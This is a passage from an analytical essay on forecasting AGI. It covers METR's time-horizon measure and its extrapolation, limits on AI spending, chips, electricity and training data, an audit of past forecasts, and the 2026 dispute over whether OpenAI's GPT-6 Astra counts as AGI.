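His examples are selective, since experts have also predicted many inventions that never came. People also sometimes act without an alarm, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. But the essay describes the events of 2026 fairly well. In April, a journalist asked researchers at METR, a small organisation that measures AI progress, how likely an intelligence explosion was to start that year. Their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

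Companies can choose a warning threshold in advance. Anthropic has one for automated research, and in August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. So even with a number fixed beforehand and access to private data, neither Anthropic nor METR could say for certain whether the threshold had been crossed.

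A sudden arrival might be easier to recognise afterwards. With r at 0.8, ability would grow about 260-fold between the 24th month and the 29th. People who disagreed about whether the system in the 24th month was AGI would find it hard to deny that the later one was, so they could date AGI's arrival to within a few months. But they might learn of this growth only when the company told them, and if Yudkowsky is right that everyone would die, nobody would be left to date it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if progress keeps accelerating, people may experience it as a series of large changes across science and technology, without any single step standing out as the arrival of AGI.

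## How far the trends in capability and spending can be projected

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive extend a trend. The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure, but notes that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If the horizon keeps growing, and companies can keep paying for the chips behind that growth, AI will take over longer and longer tasks whether or not anyone is aiming at AGI. If either the growth or the spending stops early, AGI may depend on a discovery nobody has made yet.

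### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to translate into practical terms. An employer who hears that a model scored 60% on a coding test learns little about what it could do at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
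2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. The model tries each task six times, using software that gives it tools, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve relating the model's success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

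The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is 50% for any k. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's figures in *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025). These figures imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

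The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

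The human times are a weak point because METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from only a few people, and leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with this uncertainty included. Systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting the failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that stretches all the tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. Their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

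The choice of tasks probably matters more. METR (2026) considers it the most important source of uncertainty, since only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second upwards. The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for projections. When METR enlarged its set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

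### From 27 hours to a work year

METR's older tasks became too easy, and in May 2026 it warned that they gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it added harder ones. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Growing from one hour to 27 takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months, so the 3.6-month rate is somewhat faster than the recent average. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months.

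A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. Going from 27 hours to L hours takes log₂(L/27) doublings.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, models would reach a one-year horizon in about September 2028 at the faster pace and in mid-2030 at the slower one. An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, the dates at the faster pace would come only about four months later.

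These dates are based on the assumption that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. That is mildly reassuring for the projection, since today's models are well past the 30-minute mark. But nobody has tested models on a good sample of tasks that take people months.

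METR prefers an exponential trend to an S-shaped one because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. However, the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If the horizon were following an S-curve that levels off at 2,000 hours, or one work year, its growth at 27 hours would be only about 1% slower than with no ceiling, which is far too small a difference to measure. The data are therefore consistent both with a trend that continues for decades and with one that stops at a work year.

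The trend could also become faster than exponential. A person who can manage a one-month project can often manage a one-year project too, because both require noticing mistakes and changing plans. If an AI acquired those skills, its horizon might go quickly from a month to several years. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. This is one reason *AI 2027* used a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. However, METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve of that kind.

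### What the projection leaves out

Succeeding half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. GPT-5's horizon was 5.5 times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If the same ratio holds for today's best models, their horizon is 27 hours at 50% success but only about five at 80%. The difference is 2.5 doublings, so requiring 80% success delays the dates in the table by about 9 months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which suggests that the delay won't grow. If today's best models also follow GPT-5's curve at 99% success, their horizon would be about six minutes, though METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

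How much an AI's failures matter depends on how easily its work can be checked. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer can let an AI fail nine times and keep the tenth attempt. But a company would be in serious trouble if its payroll software paid the wrong people half the time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They come with complete instructions, and the people METR timed knew as little about them as a new employee or contractor would. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might finish in far less time, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when its work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which can miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

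In October, OpenAI's success rate on delegated research tasks was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. If the tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, a curve of METR's form through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The same method gives about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than METR's latest pace but faster than its earlier one. The 80% horizon was only about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points per curve are too few for a precise estimate, especially so far below two hours, but they suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

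Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this kind of evidence to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. His comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. He compares these with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. He says the gap is growing.

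Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons at 80% success. It happens to be close to the 27 hours METR measured at 50% success. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scores recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), thinks METR's 80% horizon is on track to reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026. OpenAI's 12 minutes is one-thirtieth of that, and Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, when he compares the same models on both measures.

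A thirtyfold gap is still large, but differences in the people and the tasks explain some of it. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes them two hours might take METR's newcomers a day. They may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. A constant thirtyfold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months at METR's faster pace. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the projection fails for real research, because progress on METR's tasks would no longer carry over at a steady rate. Four months of data from one company, whose researchers choose which tasks to delegate, can't show whether the gap is growing.

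Some work has no checkable answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, and it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove good or bad. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has established a doubling time for their judgement.

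A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't apply to other fields. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon in some field were 100 times shorter than in software, it would be about 16 minutes. With the same doubling time, that field would be 6.6 doublings behind software, or two years at the faster pace and nearly four at the slower one.

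AGI has to match people at most or all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the slower fields rather than software. A one-year software horizon in 2028 would be astonishing, but it would not be enough for AGI. AGI might follow within a few years if progress in other fields is equally fast, but the wait could be much longer if fast progress depends on answers that a computer can check.

### Whether companies can keep paying

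The horizon has grown alongside large increases in computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Together, these trends have let companies use about four times as much computing power for the largest training runs each year as the year before.

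Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the 2026 plans of the four largest spenders. Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion spent in 2025. Growth at the same rate would bring the total to $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028 and almost $4.4 trillion in 2029.

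The last figure is about a seventh of annual US output, or between 3% and 4% of world output. Economies have occasionally put that large a share into one technology. British railway construction reached about 7% of national income in 1847, before investment collapsed. But AI spending can't keep growing by 80% a year for long, since two more years would take it above a tenth of world output. Spending growth will have to slow by about 2030 unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then.

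The companies would also have to earn the money back. If equipment lasts five years, the $8.8 trillion invested from 2026 to 2029 would depreciate by nearly $1.8 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, by Todd's count. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $1.8 trillion in a little over two and a half years, and the four big spenders also earn money from advertising and ordinary cloud computing, so recovering the investment isn't out of the question. But revenue would have to keep tripling. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), while its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at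 roughly $50 billion through October and November.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on running their businesses and building data centres than they take in. They can borrow or sell shares for some time, but this makes them more dependent on investors' confidence than they were when profits paid for everything. The $3 trillion covers future commitments by five companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and includes leases of up to 30 years. These commitments make a sudden halt in spending less likely, but they would make a fall in revenue more damaging.

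That confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre, particularly for companies that don't yet make a profit.

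A severe market crash would probably delay AGI without ending work on it. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many telecommunications companies went bankrupt. But people used the internet more every year, partly over the cables those companies had laid. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, so a long slump would leave less useful equipment behind.

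### Chips, electricity and text

The supply of chips limits how many companies can buy, however much they spend. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Manufacturers therefore have to meet extra demand in 2027 largely from factories they had already started building, and when supply can't keep up, some of the extra money only raises prices. If spending rises by 80% and the supply of chips by 50%, buyers pay 20% more for each chip.

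Electricity supply is as hard to expand quickly. OpenAI's Stargate project set out to build 10 gigawatts of data centres for about $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If all of the $4.4 trillion projected for 2029 went to data centres at that price, that year's construction alone would require another 87 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of the average power the United States now uses. This overstates the demand because some of the money goes to other things, but even a third of it would strain an industry that takes years to build power lines and gas turbines. Companies can ease the problem by putting their own generators beside data centres or building in countries with spare power, though this is more expensive.

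Text for pretraining may run out too. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so four times the computing power calls for twice the text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI's central estimate that year of the useful stock of public text written by people was 300 trillion tokens. If the amount needed doubles every year, it will pass that estimate in about 2028. Models can be trained on the same text about four times with little loss, which would postpone the shortage by roughly two years.

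Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past it fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world. This already works for code and mathematics, where a model can produce a million attempts and a computer can discard the wrong ones. It works less well for the kinds of judgement METR found models lack, because somebody has to decide which attempts were good.

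### Better methods in place of more chips

The strongest reply to all these limits is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three a year, and some estimates are twice as high. They multiply this by the growth in hardware and investment to get the growth in "effective compute":

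1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

If investment stayed at its 2026 level and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). A tenfold increase would then take about 18 months instead of 11.

The effect on the time horizon is uncertain but can be roughly estimated. If the number of doublings depends only on how many times effective compute has grown tenfold, each doubling would take about 60% longer. The doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.8 months, and that of seven months would become about 11. A one-year software horizon would be three years away in the first case and nearly six in the second.

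This estimate may be too optimistic, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If algorithms improved only twofold a year after spending stalled, effective compute would triple each year and take 25 months to grow tenfold.

Automated research is already expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top users of coding agents run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Chips running these agents can't be used to train the next model, so more automated research can leave fewer chips for the training runs it is supposed to improve.

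Genewein and colleagues also calculate how better methods lower the cost of existing AI abilities. If the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of four each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Prices for models that reach a fixed benchmark score have recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Such declines would make today's best results available to almost anyone, even if the leading models never improved again.

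Running more copies of an AI system at lower cost doesn't produce AGI if the system lacks some of the necessary abilities. For example, if an agent can't learn on the job, a hospital can't fix that by running a million copies of it. Genewein and colleagues recognise that each further step in ability may need exponentially more effective compute, which would make progress slow even with efficient methods. Falling costs make a complete halt in progress unlikely, but they don't guarantee that the missing abilities will appear by any particular date.

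### How past projections turned out

AI has a long history of overly optimistic forecasts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress.

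| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
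| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a wider gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having original ideas.

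He traces his other errors to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains in low test scores. If a model's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. A test on which models score 4% can therefore be much closer to being solved than it looks.

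The most accurate forecasters had expected very rapid progress. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that reading their six-month predictions as 6 to 18 months would have given good forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month. Overall, though, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

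Some bold forecasts failed in this period, though. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months behind at that year's pace. *AI 2027* projected that the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, according to a comment under tdo's post, but models did not reach three hours until April 2026.

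Todd's results are good evidence against assuming that progress will return to its old pace, but weaker evidence that the 3.6-month doubling will continue until the time horizon reaches a work year. The forecasts he scored were not independent, since faster progress in reinforcement learning probably raised the mathematics and coding scores as well as the time horizon and revenue. They also cover a period of rapid investment growth, when a forecaster would have looked skilful just by extending the steepest trend. That method would do badly in the first year that money or electricity ran short.

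Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But they expected it to solve a famous mathematical problem almost three decades later than it did. A projection of the time horizon could similarly prove accurate, with models completing year-long software projects, while most workplaces have barely changed.

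## Whether AGI has already arrived: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Some people think forecasts of AGI are out of date because AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued this in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They admitted that the best models of the day had many flaws, but predicted that decades later people would recognise them as the first true examples of AGI. If they are right, AGI arrived without a recognised moment, and historians will date it in retrospect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He also recalled that Altman had announced that September that "AGI has been achieved internally", perhaps as a joke, and taken it back within hours.

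In February 2026, *Nature* published a similar argument, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by four authors from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent, once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking. Most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do, and knowing how engineers trained a network doesn't tell anyone that. This is one reply to a critic who objects that the paper judges people and machines by their outputs alone, although engineers know that a language model works by predicting tokens.

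### Four days in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack, along with the briefing's closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era." In an interview, Brockman went slightly further, saying he personally thought "we're there".

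Some headlines were firmer than Brockman had been, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) read Brockman more carefully, as making a historical claim that only hindsight could confirm. By comparison, the first smartphone lacked most of the features phones have now, but people still date the smartphone era from it. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI", and he pointed out that a claim about an era is harder to disprove than a claim about a test score.

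Brockman's colleagues had given different answers days earlier. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there.

On launch day, ARC Prize published its own results for Astra and wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

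On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". 虎嗅's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) notes that he preceded this claim by saying OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, and followed it by saying another 400,000 processors were coming. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

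People with less financial interest in the answer were also divided. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, found that Astra could do complex, worthwhile work on its own for days. For example, it built a website of the ancient Library of Alexandria that visitors could walk through, with readable scrolls and rival historical accounts of the library's decline. The project took programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which usually come from different people. Ben Goertzel, whose book first carried the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

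### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, looked for evidence a week after the launch. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. It also says that no test for AGI has general acceptance, so it compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. Public results tell us much more about some of these tests than about others:

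| Proposed test | What a system has to do | Public evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Alan Turing) | Converse as a person would | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7% without |
| Employment test (Nils Nilsson) | Do the jobs people do for pay | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of professional work |
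| Marcus–Brundage test | Complete at least eight of ten difficult tasks | On launch day, Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | A model can't take it without a robot |
| Robot student test | Earn a university degree by taking classes as people do | A degree takes years, and Astra was a week old |
| Piaget–MacGyver Room | Pass any test an examiner improvises from the objects in a room | Needs a robot or a simulated room |

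The lack of direct evidence on whether Astra would pass Turing's test probably doesn't matter. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Astra could presumably do as well. The Lovelace Test is harder to apply. Nearly everything a language model writes would pass on a loose reading, because nobody can trace exactly why a network with billions of parameters wrote a particular sentence, but nothing would pass on a strict reading, because the model's designers can always say that it learned from its training data.

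ARC-AGI-3 provides the strongest direct evidence that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. It still had two good reasons not to call Astra AGI. First, its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Second, it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special memory features, and Astra could not. ARC Prize did not raise its standard in response to Astra's result, since it had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says "general" probably means "there will never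 be a single test".

OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closest to Nilsson's employment test. Scores of 41.4% and 59.3% show that Astra often failed at professional tasks, but not whether it outperformed people. A score of 41% would be impressive if skilled workers averaged 30% and poor if they averaged 90%. OpenAI has a better test, GDPval, in which experts compare AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. But the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Brockman therefore welcomed people to the AGI era without publishing the most relevant evidence on whether Astra met the company's definition.

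The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage test come from a bet that Marcus made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Many people can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Almost nobody could complete eight of the ten, so passing the test would be strong evidence that a system is AGI, but failing it would be very weak evidence that it isn't. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying that no AI had completed any of the tasks, but this may have quickly become outdated. One task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had done this for the new Navier–Stokes proof, although the task covers arbitrary proofs, so a single one is not enough to complete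 it.

A more capable internal model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof itself. The AGI Society sensibly concludes that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence of what Astra can do. The same applies to the robots and self-driving cars on its longer list of benchmarks, since a Waymo car's safety record isn't evidence of the generality of a language model that has never driven a car. Someone who believes in patchwork AGI could reply that the whole collection should be judged together, but Brockman and Huang were talking about one model.

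*A Definition of AGI* (2025), to which Marcus contributed, takes a more systematic approach. It adapts human intelligence tests to score AI from 0 to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. A total can easily hide a serious weakness, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. If this ability makes up a tenth of the score, a system without it can still reach 90%, though few employers would consider that system 90% as useful as a human colleague.

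Astra had clearly met a demanding standard for learning unfamiliar games efficiently. It had not shown that it could do most paid work better than people, and it could not attempt the physical tests. Those tests matter only if AGI includes physical work, which Morris and colleagues exclude from their definition. These results can't be combined into an overall verdict because nobody has agreed how many of the tests a system must pass.

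### One firm that said yes

The research and advisory firm Forrester avoided part of this problem by writing down its criteria in August 2025. For the first stage of AGI, it requires a system to build tools, learn and collaborate. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judged that Astra met these criteria. Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of a game. It learned within a session, though it kept nothing afterwards. Collaboration was its weakest point, but there was some evidence of it. In one demonstration, OpenAI asked for a job-search site for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter.

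Forrester accuses critics such as Marcus of pushing the meaning of AGI towards superintelligence. That is a fair objection to using the Nobel Prize as a standard, but Forrester's own standard is very low. Its first stage requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision". Such a system isn't general in the ordinary sense. Forrester calls this stage "competent", but Morris and colleagues use that word for a system that matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, so two companies could both announce "competent AGI" and mean very different systems.

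### The clause that would have required a decision

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft might have required someone to rule on Brockman's claim. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion in return for rights to its technology. Those rights would not cover anything OpenAI developed after its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. This exclusion was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's property, but, as 虎嗅 explains, the contract did not clearly define AGI.

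In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger, which required OpenAI to have systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. This would have been easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, but profits are poor evidence of AGI. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A laboratory could also build AGI and make no money from it for years.

The companies revised the terms again on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. According to the account in 虎嗅, a confirmation would have had two main effects:

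- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel confirmed AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure had not changed. They abandoned both in an agreement of 27 April 2026, under which the revenue share ends in 2030 and the licence to models and products ends in 2032, regardless of how far the technology has progressed.

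The old terms gave both companies a strong reason to argue. Suppose OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. For each year earlier that the panel declared AGI, OpenAI would have kept $10 billion that it otherwise owed Microsoft. With that much money at stake, Brockman could hardly have called AGI a spiritual concept. OpenAI would have had to produce evidence, Microsoft would have looked for weaknesses in that evidence, and the panel would have had to choose a standard.

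The panel's ruling would have put a date on record even if progress had been perfectly smooth. Outsiders might not have recognised that date as AGI's arrival, because they could have rejected the panel's standard or suspected that OpenAI was declaring AGI to save money, but they would have had a published yes or no to argue about. No government body had to give such an answer either. Constantin notes that the American review of Astra before its release was voluntary and that Europe had no check at that stage. The companies had good commercial reasons to prefer fixed dates, and their decision doesn't show that they thought AGI was near or far. But it removed the only formal procedure through which the public might have learned, in September, whether AGI had arrived.

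### What the dispute is evidence of

Newspapers around the world reported the September announcement, and the two men who made it lead some of the most important companies in AI. But AGI's arrival counts as recognised only if most informed observers accept the date, and they did not. If historians eventually choose 3 September 2026, the people best placed to judge will have heard the claim at the time and mostly disagreed with it.

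虎嗅 takes the dispute itself as a sign that AGI had not arrived. It reasons that the arrival of AGI should have ended the dispute, yet three executives at one company gave three different answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly suggested that a momentous achievement ought to be obvious. But the dispute is strong evidence against AGI only for people who already expect AGI to be unmistakable. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that Astra is AGI, and thinks a dispute would be 90% likely if it were not. If they think a dispute would be only 5% likely if Astra were AGI, the dispute should lower their belief to about 5%. If they think a dispute would still be 60% likely, their belief should fall only to 40%.

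This disagreement is also what we would expect if AGI arrived gradually. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI existed in 2023, Chen and colleagues thought so by February 2026, and Brockman and Forrester joined them in September. Altman expected to agree by the end of the year, while ARC Prize and Marcus were still unconvinced. Citing Karpathy, 吴 (2026) suggests in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that people may find no turning point even when they look back.

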